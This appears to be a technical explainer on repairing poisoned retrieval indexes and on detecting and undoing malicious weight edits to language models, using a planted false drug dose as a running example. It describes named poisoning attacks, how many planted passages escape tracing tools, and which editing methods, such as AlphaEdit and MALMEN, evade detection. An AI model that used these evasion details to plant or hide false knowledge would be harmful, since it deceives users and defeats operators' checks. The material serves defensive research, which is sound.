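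Queries this close to a deleted vector are the most likely to be affected, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary questions. But the reported question about drug A is that close, because the attacker wrote the passage to be close to it. Until someone rebuilds the index, it may therefore return different passages than it would have without the attack. Rebuilding also destroys evidence, so the investigator should first save the poisoned passages with their sources and upload dates.

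### How many poisoned passages survive

RAGForensics had a false negative rate of at most 3.2% in its main tests. If an attacker targets 100 questions with five passages each, a 3.2% rate would leave 500 × 0.032 = 16 poisoned passages in the index.

The number of questions they affect depends on how they are spread. If the tool has an independent 3.2% chance of missing each passage, the share of questions that keep at least one is

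$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^5 \approx 0.15$$

or about 15 questions, and only about one of those keeps two or more. If the tool instead tends to fail on a whole question at a time, the 16 passages could all belong to four questions.

Poisoned passages that RAGForensics misses can also still do harm. The search stops once the judge model has labeled all of the top five passages benign, and a poisoned passage that it mislabeled is one of those five. The retriever will therefore keep passing that passage to the answering model whenever someone asks the question.

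The 3.2% also covers only questions that somebody reported. If users report 30 of the 100 questions, the tool examines 150 poisoned passages and misses about five, but it never examines the other 350. To find those, the operator has to check everything else that came from the same accounts or websites as the passages already caught.

A second attacker can cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on questions that several attackers had poisoned with different false answers, only one of which the user had seen. The tool traced that answer to its passages with at least 98% accuracy. But deleting those passages lets another attacker's passages move into the top five. The system might then give Drug A's maximum dose as 4 mg instead of 400 mg, and the original complaint would look resolved.

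### When one survivor is enough

With five poisoned passages per question and no defence, the nine attacks in the RAGOrigin study succeeded on 69% to 100% of questions. After the team deleted the passages that RAGOrigin flagged, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of the questions where they had previously worked. After deletions based on RAGForensics, the five attacks that plant a particular answer succeeded on at most 5% of such questions.

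RAGForensics misses most of the poisoned passages in the refusal attacks, so these attacks give some indication of how attack success depends on the number of passages left. The table shows both for Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The average number left is the share missed multiplied by five.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoned passages missed | Average left per question | Questions still refused |
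|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, HotpotQA | 54% | 2.7 | 56% |
| Jamming, Natural Questions | 61% | 3.1 | 68% |
| BadRAG, HotpotQA | 77% | 3.9 | 69% |
| BadRAG, Natural Questions | 79% | 4.0 | 78% |
| Phantom, Natural Questions | 79% | 4.0 | 90% |
| AgentPoison, Natural Questions | 80% | 4.0 | 93% |
| Jamming, HotpotQA | 84% | 4.2 | 89% |
| Phantom, HotpotQA | 87% | 4.4 | 74% |

More surviving poisoned passages generally meant more refusals, though not in every case. In the first row, if the tool had missed each passage independently, about 98% of questions would have kept at least one, yet only 56% still got a refusal. Either questions with only one or two surviving passages often didn't get a refusal, or the misses were concentrated in some questions while others had all their poisoned passages deleted. These averages can't separate the two explanations, but the second seems likely to play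 a part, because an instruction that misleads the judge in one passage will probably mislead it in the others written for the same question.

A poisoned passage that escapes deletion matters most when nothing else in the top five retrieved passages contradicts it. If the other four all give 40 mg, the prompt contains the false figure once and the true one four times. If drug A is obscure and the other four are about storage and side effects, the poisoned passage is the only one with a number. An attacker can arrange this. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who deletes every passage with the correct answer, as a dishonest administrator could. RAGOrigin still found the poisoned passages, but removing them doesn't restore the deleted ones.

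Some attacks need only one passage. Cui and Liu cite research on such attacks, including one in which a single "blocker" document reliably makes the system refuse a chosen question. If the passage survives deletion, the attack on that question still works.

Other attacks fail unless several passages are in the prompt together. In the multi-step attack that Zhang and colleagues built, one passage names one chief executive of Apple for 2024 and another for 2026, and gives 2024 as the current year. The second passage contains an instruction to answer only for 2026. With only the first passage in the prompt, the model answers correctly. Deleting either passage would therefore normally stop the attack, but if the other is left in place, an attacker who returns needs to add only one new passage.

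Robust answering methods are more useful after an incomplete deletion than before it, because fewer of the retrieved passages are poisoned. RobustRAG fails when more than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, so it can still answer correctly with one poisoned passage left among five, provided that the sound passages contain the answer. An operator could use such a method for the affected questions while the checks continue.

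### Sound passages lost in the repair

At its highest false positive rate, RAGForensics wrongly flags about one sound passage in every seven reports, so a repair covering 100 questions would delete about 14 sound passages. All of these would be close to the questions the attacker chose, where losing sound text does the most harm. Moving flagged passages to a separate store, where a pharmacist can review them, has the same immediate effect on answers as deletion and is easier to reverse.

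Deleting a whole passage also removes the sound sentences around the planted one. Cui and Liu point out that databases often store text in large chunks for efficiency, which makes this loss worse. But they expect that a short poisoned span left behind could work again after the operator divides the documents differently, rebuilds the index or receives a slightly different question.

An operator can use the spans RAGCharacter locates to edit a passage instead of deleting it. The edit has to remove the false claim, not just the smallest span whose removal stops the error. The edited text also needs a new vector, which may change the passage's rank. In Lucene, an update is a deletion followed by an addition, so the old version stays on disk until the next merge.

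If no sound passage gives the dose, the operator has to add one. For errors that no attacker caused, Zhang and colleagues propose inserting a correct passage together with a "retrieval proxy", extra text that gets the passage into the top-K, which improved accuracy on all three of their datasets. The method resembles PoisonedRAG's but inserts a true claim instead of a false one. Because the passage is designed to rank highly for its question, someone has to update it if the approved dose changes.

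### Copies outside the index

The operator should first check the passage's source. Many indexes draw on sources such as Wikipedia, and Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who poison those sources so that the false text enters the index. If the operator deletes the passage but the source page still gives 400 mg, the next scheduled import can add it again, possibly with a new identifier. The operator should pause imports from that source before deleting anything, and resume them only after somebody has corrected or replaced the source.

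Caches may hold older material. Pinecone identifies cached references as the main risk in its storage cleanup, because they may still point to a file that newer data has replaced. Many applications also cache finished answers to save computation. If the system stored "400 mg" as the answer to a common question, it can return that answer without searching the index. The operator can clear these caches completely, since the system will rebuild them from the repaired index, though some answers will be slower.

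Conversation histories can also keep the false dose. If a user who received the wrong figure yesterday continues the same conversation today, the earlier answer is part of the prompt. RAGOrigin handles only single questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work. To identify errors that no attack caused, RAGForensics asks the question again after deletion. This test could mislead an operator who asks in the same conversation, because the model may repeat its earlier wrong answer even though every poisoned passage is gone.

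Summaries and knowledge graphs are harder to clean because they restate passages instead of copying them. Some systems have a language model condense many passages into one summary, or extract facts from them as triples such as (drug A, maximum daily dose, 400 mg). Deleting the original passage changes neither. If the system recorded which passages each summary or triple came from, the operator can find and regenerate the affected ones. Without that record, the operator has to search for the false claim itself, and a search for "400 mg" would miss a summary that says "ten times the usual dose". A triple should stay if only one of several passages supporting it was poisoned, so the record has to list every source.

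An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, may keep a long-term memory of notes that it searches later. Cui and Liu mention attacks on long-lived knowledge stores whose effects persist and appear only for certain queries. Tracing can identify the attacker's own texts. RAGOrigin did so with accuracy that rounds to 100% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA when tested against AgentPoison, an attack from research on agents. But the attacker's texts in that test were in an ordinary index, not an agent's memory.

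A note that the agent wrote after reading a poisoned passage is the agent's own text and may not mention where the figure came from. RAGOrigin should still be able to search the notes if the operator can read them, but the operator would have to run it on the agent's memory as well as on the index.

The most serious copy of the false dose is in training data. If a developer fine-tunes the next model on logged conversations, the false dose can pass from the index into the weights. In the drug A example, up to 600 wrong answers reached users, so the log may contain up to 600 conversations that repeat 400 mg, and deleting the passage does not remove them. Removing them is simple before training starts, because the log also contains the questions and, with the logging that RAGCharacter uses, the identifiers of the retrieved passages. After training, the operator has to find and undo what the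 model learned, which takes much more work.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

An operator can replace the whole index with a snapshot from before the attack instead of tracing each poisoned passage. This removes poisoned passages that nobody has reported and restores sound ones that the attacker deleted. The operator only needs a reliable date for the start of the attack, but that may be hard to establish. The upload dates of traced passages may not reveal it, because the attacker may have planted others earlier.

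Restoring a snapshot discards every legitimate change made since it was taken. Suppose the index receives 500 updates a day, nine days pass before anyone recognises the attack, and locating the passages takes another day. Restoring the index then discards about 5,000 sound updates, including any new safety warnings. It also brings back passages the operator had withdrawn, and may bring back records that people had asked the operator to erase, which can breach data-protection law. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that backups kept deleted vectors in fully usable form, and rebuilding the live index later doesn't remove them from copies made earlier.

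A snapshot may be more useful for comparison than for replacement. Comparing it with the current index produces a list of everything added, changed or deleted since the snapshot was taken. In the example, the list has about 5,000 entries plus the attacker's, and staff can sort it by source and author far more easily than an index of several million passages. They can then remove suspicious additions, recover sound passages that disappeared, and keep legitimate updates. If most of the list came from sources that nobody can check, a full restoration is safer.

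### Replaying the reported questions

To check the repair, the operator asks the reported questions again and compares the answers with verified ones. Checking only that the old wrong answer is gone would miss a false dose planted by a second attacker, or a system that now gives no dose because the repair removed the correct passages.

A fair test of the repair compares the system's score with its score on the same questions before the poisoning, if the operator has one. A perfect score is the wrong target because retrieval systems make mistakes even without an attack. In the RAGOrigin study, the system answered between 80% and 94% of the target questions correctly before the poisoning, depending on the dataset.

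Paraphrases matter because each wording can produce a different ranking. A surviving passage that ranks sixth for "What is the maximum daily dose of drug A?" may rank third for "How much drug A can I take in a day?" The operator should therefore inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answers, including passages some way below the top five. A surviving passage in sixth place could also reach the model if somebody later raises K.

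Each question needs several replays, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If surviving poisoned text brings back the false dose in 30% of attempts, one replay misses it 70% of the time, five all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it about 3% of the time. Each replay has to bypass cached answers and start a new conversation, or it will test old text instead of the repaired index.

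The timing of a replay also affects its result. Qdrant describes an option that limits searches to fully indexed segments. With this option on, a newly added passage can appear in the results, disappear while the database reorganises its segments, and return when that work finishes. A replay run before the passage disappears would find the new 40 mg passage, but a user asking an hour later might not. A surviving poisoned passage could be hidden in the same way during the test. The operator should run the replay after the database has finished reorganising, and again after the next import from outside sources to check whether the false passage has come back.

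## How can a malicious edit to a model's weights be detected?

People can't spot an edit by reading a model's weights, but an operator who kept a trusted copy of the model, or even just a fingerprint of it, can detect the change in minutes. Without either, the operator has to look for traces that editing methods tend to leave in the model's answers, internal values or weights, and some methods leave very few.

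### With a trusted copy or fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The operator computes the hash when the model arrives, stores it where someone with write access to the weights can't alter it, and regularly recomputes it to compare with the stored copy. In the drug A example, a nightly check would reveal the edit within a day, even if no user questioned the 400 mg answer.

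A single hash of the whole weights file shows only that something changed. If the operator stores a separate hash for each matrix, a mismatch also shows which matrix changed. ROME alters one matrix in one layer, so only one hash would differ. MEMIT, a later method that can write thousands of facts at once, alters matrices in several layers, so several hashes would differ.

With a full copy of the original weights, the investigator can subtract them from the current ones to get the update matrix, which for ROME is $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. Every row is a multiple of the same row, a pattern that ordinary training would hardly produce. Multiplying any nonzero row by $C$ gives a vector in the direction of $k_*$, the key for the edited subject. The investigator can then run a list of drug names through the model to see which one has a key pointing the same way. According to *The Tokens Remember*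 (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026), a published method called KSTER also recovers the subject of an edit by analysing this difference. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls it trivial to determine whether someone has edited a model when the original weights are available.

Legitimate changes make the comparison harder. If the developer has fine-tuned the model since making the copy, nearly every weight differs, and the planted fact is hard to pick out. *Watch the Weights* (2025) deals with that case by analysing the weights of models fine-tuned from an open base. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory also changes the hash. The operator therefore needs a new hash after each authorised change and a record of who made the change.

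A publisher can sign a model file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The signature is still valid if an employee edits the model to give a dose of 400 mg instead of 40 mg before the company signs it. Attackers can also sign models that they publish under their own names. Checking the file on disk does not detect changes to the copy already running in a server's memory.

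In their paper on the safety risks of editing, Youssef and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face let people download a model, modify it and upload it again, sometimes under a name similar to the original. Neither the platform nor a third party verifies that the new version results from the training its publisher describes. In their example, an attacker publishes a model that summarises news better than the original but also carries planted political claims. A signature on that model would confirm only that the attacker published it. They want verification that a model results only from the claimed training, which would be much harder than checking a hash. They also suggest badges for publishers who disclose their edits, but an attacker has no reason to disclose a malicious edit honestly.

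### Checking one suspect fact

Suppose the operator has no trusted copy, and a user has reported the 400 mg answer. The operator wants to know whether the model learned the figure in training or somebody edited it in. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from Youssef's group, introduced this task and a simple classifier trained for it.

The team edited 1,000 facts into each of two models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), then asked the edited models about the facts in new wording. For each question, they recorded the 1,000 highest next-word probabilities and the hidden state, which is the vector the model's last layer computes at the last word of the question. They trained the classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. Editing tends to make a model unusually confident in the planted answer, and this confidence appears in both measurements.

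The table gives the classifier's F1 scores on facts it had not seen. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Each cell gives the lower and higher score from two datasets: zsRE, a set of factual questions, and CounterFact, a set of false statements written for research on editing.

| Editing method | How it works | F1, GPT2-XL | F1, GPT-J |
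|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Calculates a change to one matrix | 93–97% | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | Calculates changes to several layers | 74–75% | 78–89% |
| MEND | Trains a helper network to predict the weight changes | 54–73% | 59–81% |
| MALMEN | As MEND, but for many facts at once | 68–70% | 62–76% |

On unedited models, the classifier scored between 46% and 50%, no better than guessing. MEND and MALMEN edits were harder to detect, possibly because they mostly change the last few layers and affect edited and unedited facts more similarly.

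The operator can't train this classifier on the suspect model, because that requires knowing some of the edited facts. The team instead planted edits in the public model that the suspect one came from and trained the classifier on those. This worked in tests on versions of the same models that had been further trained to follow instructions. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the score was 95%, compared with 96.6% when the training and test facts came from the same model.

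The classifier can fail when the planted facts differ in kind from its training examples. When the team trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, scores for ROME edits stayed between 83% and 91%. For MALMEN edits, training on zsRE and testing on CounterFact lowered the score to 26% on GPT-J and 7% on GPT2-XL, so the classifier probably missed nearly all the edited facts in GPT2-XL. In all these tests, the team also knew which editing method had been used, but an investigator usually wouldn't.

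*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found that a lightweight classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits. Baser and colleagues developed a test that needs only the released model, not training examples. It identified modified facts with an average F1 of 84.2% across six editing and unlearning methods.

Li and colleagues tested eight classifiers that sort facts into four harmful types of edit (misinformation, offensive content, misleading behaviour and bias), harmless updates, and unedited facts. Across four models of up to 13 billion parameters and three editing methods, the average F1 was 0.745, and even the best case had an error rate of almost 14%. Some classifiers used only the model's answers and word probabilities, as a customer of a closed model would have to, and the best of these did about as well as the best that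 used hidden states.

Li and colleagues found that untouched facts were the hardest category to recognise, because the classifiers tended to label them as edited. This would produce many false alarms in a search for one planted fact among thousands. The classifiers would also probably struggle to identify a false dose as malicious. Changing 40 mg to 400 mg has the same form as a legitimate update after a regulator revises a limit, so a classifier that doesn't know the correct dose would have little reason to call the edit malicious.

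Suppose a hospital used the earlier ROME classifier to check 2,000 drug doses, one of which an attacker had changed. On GPT-J and CounterFact, the classifier flagged 90% of the edited facts, and 91% of the facts it flagged were edited. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the unedited ones. At that rate, the hospital would get about 170 false alarms. It would be simpler to run the same nightly check against verified answers that works for a retrieval index. A classifier is more useful after the operator has found a wrong answer, when it can help decide whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary mistake.

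### Testing the weights without a list of suspects

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for signs of editing in the weights themselves. Their main tool is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0$$

Each piece is a column $u_i$ of length 1 multiplied by a row $v_i^{\top}$ of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the piece, and the number of pieces, $r$, is the rank of the matrix. A bottom-rank approximation leaves out the $k$ largest pieces and adds up the rest:

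$$\tilde{M}^{(r,k)}=\sum_{i=k+1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If a matrix has singular values 9, 3, 2 and 1, the approximation with $k=1$ drops the component with singular value 9 and keeps the other three.

ROME's update has the same form as one of these pieces, and it must be strong enough to make the model give the planted answer. Youssef and colleagues therefore expected it to be among the largest pieces of the edited matrix. They scored how closely the rows of each piece matched the direction of the update's rows, with 1 meaning the same direction. In GPT2-XL the largest piece scored 0.98, so it was nearly the edit itself. In GPT-J the largest piece scored 0.77 and the second 0.45. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the largest piece scored only 0.20 and the next three scored higher, so the edit was spread over several pieces. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 showed the same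 pattern as GPT-J but with lower scores.

Leaving out the largest pieces should therefore change the behaviour of an edited matrix more than that of a clean one. The test works as follows:

1. Take 100 passages of unrelated text and have the model continue each one by five tokens, always choosing the most probable token.
2. Replace the matrix with its bottom-rank approximation for $k=1$ and repeat, then do the same for every $k$ up to 15.
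3. For each passage, count how many different continuations the 16 versions produced, and average the counts.

A count of 1 means that leaving out the largest pieces made no difference. With ROME edits, the average count was 2.46 for GPT-J, compared with 1.37 for the clean weights, and 1.84 for Llama 3, compared with 1.36. The passages were unrelated to the edited facts, so the investigator doesn't need to know what the attacker planted.

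Edited and clean weights differ on average, but Youssef and colleagues set no threshold for judging a single model and give no rate of false alarms. The accuracy of a test would depend on how much the count varies between models. Suppose an investigator sets the threshold for Llama 3 at 1.60, halfway between the two averages. If the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test would misjudge fewer than 1% of models. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would misjudge about 21%. For GPT-J, whose averages are further apart, the same standard deviation would give an error rate of about 3.5%.

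When few models have been edited, even a test with a low error rate can flag mostly clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public platform has an edit and the test wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, it flags about ten clean models for every edited one. So the count could help an operator choose which models to examine further, but it isn't enough to accuse a publisher.

An investigator without a clean copy also doesn't know what the count was before the edit. The clean averages for GPT-J and Llama 3 were almost the same, which suggests that a common baseline might exist, but two models are too few to establish one. The investigator could instead compare the suspect model's layers with each other, since ROME alters only one of them. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so this would take 32 × 16 × 100 = 51,200 short continuations, a modest amount of computing. But clean layers may also differ from each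 other, and the published test compared edited weights only with their unedited originals.

For the two GPT models, a simpler sign of an edit is that the rows of the edited matrix become more alike. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row, and in these models more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction. The rows' average similarity rose more than 175-fold for one type of fact in GPT2-XL and more than 25-fold for one in GPT-J, so the edited layer was easy to find. In Llama 3, about half of the rows moved in each direction and their similarity barely changed, so a check based on similarity would have missed every edit.

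Later work may lead to better tests. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a common subset of the altered weights, whichever fact they change. A detector could concentrate on those weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether leading AI models can find a poisoned model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. OpenAI's Astra flagged a small language model poisoned during training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven. For the fine-tuned model, it mostly pointed to weights linked to ending a text and concluded that the model had learned to stop early. None of the AI models tested as detectors described the malicious behaviour or found its trigger. Because the experiments used poisoned training, they provide little evidence of how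 well the approach would detect a single edited fact.

### EditScope: recovering the planted answer

A positive test result doesn't show which fact the attacker changed. EditScope, also from Youssef and colleagues, is designed to recover the new object, such as "400 mg", from the edited matrix.

One method treats the edited matrix as the input and trains the model to output the object that the edit planted. Training uses many versions of one matrix, each with a single known edit. Each version is inserted into the model in turn, and the model learns to produce that version's planted object when given five meaningless tokens in place of a question. The five tokens never change, so the model can get the right answer only from the matrix. Training adjusts the other weights in a single layer and leaves the edited matrix unchanged.

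The training set had 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, which are kinds of fact such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. The team used another 100 matrices to decide when to stop training. They then tested EditScope on 300 new edits from the same relations and 330 edits from 11 new relations. The table shows how often EditScope produced the planted object.

| Editing method | Model | Same relations | New relations |
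|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope does well on ROME because ROME overdoes the edit, so the planted object dominates the matrix. Accuracy dropped slightly on a second dataset with longer objects. A dose such as "400 mg" might therefore be a little harder to recover than a one-word city name, because it is longer.

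In the drug A case, the investigator would learn that somebody had planted "400 mg" but not for which drug. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. With two possible relations, it was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With 30, accuracy fell to 65% for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. If the object were "400 mg" and the predicted relation were "maximum dose", the investigator could ask the model for every drug's maximum dose and check those for which it answers 400 mg.

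Youssef and colleagues made the 600 training matrices by editing the original model. An investigator who has the original can already find the change by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's, though EditScope would still help to turn the change into a word. An investigator who has only the suspect model would have to add the training edits on top of the attacker's, so every training matrix would contain "400 mg" as well as a known object. EditScope might still work in that case, but the tests didn't cover it.

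### Edits that escape these tests

EditScope failed almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit limits each change to directions that should disturb the model's other knowledge as little as possible, and Youssef and colleagues think this keeps the planted object from becoming too strong. The count of distinct continuations would probably miss these edits too, because it leaves out at most 15 pieces of a matrix. The team's most successful reversal of the edits required leaving out 475 pieces of each altered matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. AlphaEdit was among the six methods that Baser and colleagues tested, so checking a particular fact may still catch an edit if the operator suspects that fact.

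EditScope recovered 91% of the objects that MEMIT planted in Qwen2.5 but only 66% of those it planted in Mistral 7B, although the team thinks better settings could improve the Mistral result. MALMEN left such faint traces that the early classifiers could miss its edits, and EditScope's tests did not include MALMEN.

The EditScope tests also assumed that each model carried one edit. A company that regularly corrects its model by editing may have hundreds of legitimate changes in the same matrices, and an attacker could add one more. EditScope produces a single answer, so it might return an object from a harmless edit, or one that no edit inserted. The tests covered models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the traces would be as easy to find in much larger ones.

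### Contradictions in conversation

An edited model may also contradict itself. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to plant 50 false facts, one at a time, in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. GPT-4 played a user who talked to the edited model about related topics without mentioning the planted answer, and people then read the conversations. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the planted answer, then returned to the original one. In another 22%, it withdrew the planted answer without settling on either. In one conversation, a model edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote the novel *Misery* brought up that Dawkins is a biologist, then gave confused answers about who the author was.

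Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it, so a related question may bring it back. This fits the finding by Elhelo and colleagues that a model can use different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. For drug A, an operator could ask for the maximum daily dose and then ask how many 20 mg tablets a patient may take in a day. If the model answers "400 mg" and "two tablets", somebody should investigate, because two tablets contain only 40 mg. A program could ask such pairs of questions for every drug on a list, without a clean copy of the model or access to its weights.

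Challenging the answer produced even more reversals. When Ma and colleagues asked direct questions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model edited with ROME, it gave the planted answer 99.9% of the time. When they challenged that answer, the model kept it only 17% of the time and returned to the original 41% of the time. For MEMIT, the figures were 24% and 34%. One of their two challenges suggested the original answer, though, so the model may sometimes have been agreeing with the user.

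A contradiction therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the model was edited. Unedited chat models also make mistakes and back down when users object, and the percentages from the 50 conversations describe only edited models. Ma and colleagues also found that widely known facts are harder to edit robustly. Drug A is obscure, so its planted dose may hold up better in conversation than a false claim about a famous novel. If the model had no dose for drug A before the attack, it has no earlier answer to return to and may repeat 400 mg however long the conversation lasts.

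## Can a weight edit be undone cleanly?

An operator who kept a clean copy of the weights can undo an edit exactly, in about the time it takes to copy a file. Without a copy, the best published method removes nearly all the planted answers in some models but restores the original answer only 63% to 94% of the time. Those results are for ROME, one of the easier editing methods to reverse.

### Putting the original weights back

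The simplest repair is to overwrite the altered weights with the saved ones. If the operator stored a hash for each matrix, only the matrices whose hashes changed need replacing. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix that ROME alters holds about 59 million numbers, or roughly 117 MB at 16 bits each. Every server running the model then has to load the restored weights, because the altered ones are still in memory.

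If the hash of the repaired file matches the one recorded before the attack, the two files are identical, and the model will answer as it did before. The repair meets the strictest standard and doesn't need to be tested with paraphrases.

The difficulty is the legitimate edits made since the copy was saved. Suppose the company has corrected 30 other facts by editing. If $W_0$ is the saved matrix, $\Delta_i$ the update matrix of each legitimate edit and $\Delta_a$ the attacker's, the current matrix is

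$$W_{\text{now}} = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{30}\Delta_i + \Delta_a$$

Restoring $W_0$ removes the attack and all 30 corrections. An operator who stored the update matrices can then add the 30 legitimate ones back. If $\Delta_a$ was stored too, the operator can instead subtract it from the current matrix. OneEdit, a system for managing edits to language models, keeps a cache of updates for this purpose. ROME updates take little storage because each is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, and only the two vectors need to be stored. For Llama 3 8B, they total 18,432 numbers, or about 74 KB at 32 bits per number.

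An attacker who edits the weights file directly leaves no record in the cache. The operator can still remove the edit by rebuilding the matrix from $W_0$ and the 30 stored updates, provided that the attacker couldn't alter the cache or the saved copy of $W_0$.

Adding or subtracting stored updates is not always exact, because each edit depends on the weights it found. Suppose the attacker edited drug A, and a legitimate edit with key $k_l$ and value $v_l$ came later. ROME chose $\Delta_l$ so that the matrix, with the attack already in it, would return exactly $v_l$. Without the attack, the matrix returns

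$$(W_0+\Delta_l)\,k_l = v_l - \Delta_a k_l$$

If the later edit was about another drug, the keys have little in common and the error $\Delta_a k_l$ should be close to zero. If it was also about drug A, the keys are nearly the same, and the error is about as large as the change the attacker made. The operator should rerun later edits about drug A from a log that records each edit's prompt and new answer, in order, instead of reusing their stored matrices.

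Rounding causes a smaller problem. Computers store weights with limited precision, so adding a matrix and then subtracting it may not restore exactly the original numbers. If it doesn't, the model's answers will hardly change, but the hash of its weights won't match the original hash.

### What goes wrong when the largest component is dropped

Without the original weights or the update matrix, the operator can try a bottom-rank approximation, which rebuilds the edited matrix without its largest singular components. A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the problem. Start with the identity matrix and let the attacker add 9 to the first entry:

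$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are now 10 and 1. Dropping the largest component leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the decomposition's single component of size 10 erases the edit, but also the original 1 in the first entry. The decomposition can't separate that 1 from the 9 the attacker added. Subtracting the stored update, the matrix with the 9, restores the identity exactly.

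Dropping the largest component can also miss the edit. Suppose the clean matrix has 10 and 1 on the diagonal, and the attacker raises the 1 to 3. The largest component is still the 10, which the attacker didn't change, so dropping it destroys good weights and leaves the edit in place.

Real matrices have thousands of components, so losing a few usually matters much less than in a 2×2 matrix. The method works well when the attacker's update is large compared with the rest of the matrix and badly when it is small.

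### Reversal without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues tested this repair on 310 ROME edits, ten for each of 31 relations. Each edited model contained one false fact. They removed between 0 and 15 components from the edited matrix, asked the model about the fact again, and compared the first token of its answer with that of the unedited model's answer.

The table shows the number of dropped components, $k$, that worked best for each model. The last column is what remains after subtracting the two columns before it, so it is approximate.

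| Model | Original answer back at $k=1$ | Best $k$ | Original answer back | Planted answer remains | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 4% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 11% |

In GPT2-XL, dropping the largest component is enough to undo the edit, because that component is almost identical to the attacker's update. In Llama 3, the update is spread over several components, so the operator has to drop more of them. In Qwen2.5, a quarter of the planted answers remain even at the best setting.

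On a second dataset with more varied relations, the best results were 97% for GPT2-XL, 84% for GPT-J and 73% for Llama 3. r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, gave almost the same results as ROME.

The answers in the last column are especially worrying when the edited fact is a drug dose. In one published example, the attacker changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium. Llama 3 completed the sentence with Canada before the edit and with the United States after the repair. Youssef and colleagues point out that repaired answers tend to be close in meaning to the originals, but 30 mg is still the wrong dose when the right one is 40 mg. The lowest standard of repair, which requires only that the reported answer no longer appears, would miss this kind of error.

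Youssef and colleagues also compared the full next-token probability distributions using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Dropping 15 components reduced the average divergence relative to the unedited model from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT2-XL, from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5. The repair therefore restores more than the most likely token, though results vary widely between facts in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

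The accuracy figures are based only on the first token, so they could be misleading for numbers. Some models split numbers into single digits, so "40 mg" and "400 mg" both begin with the token "4". If the original answer was "40 mg", the test would count it as restored even if the model wrote "400 mg", so an operator checking a dose has to read the whole answer.

### Choosing how much to drop

The operator also has to choose $k$, and finding the best value requires a comparison with the unedited model, which the operator doesn't have. This hardly matters for ROME because accuracy levels off well before $k = 15$ in all four models, which makes dropping 15 components a reasonable default.

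For other editing methods, the result depends heavily on $k$, the number of components dropped from each altered matrix. With MEND, which trains a helper network, dropping one component in GPT-J restored 71% of the original answers, but dropping two restored only 11%. With MEMIT, the best result was 55% in Qwen2.5, with about 33 components dropped, and 75% in Mistral 7B, with 54 dropped. An investigator who doesn't know which method the attacker used could try several values of $k$ on facts with verified answers, including the reported one. This takes only a few minutes of computing per value but requires a list of verified answers.

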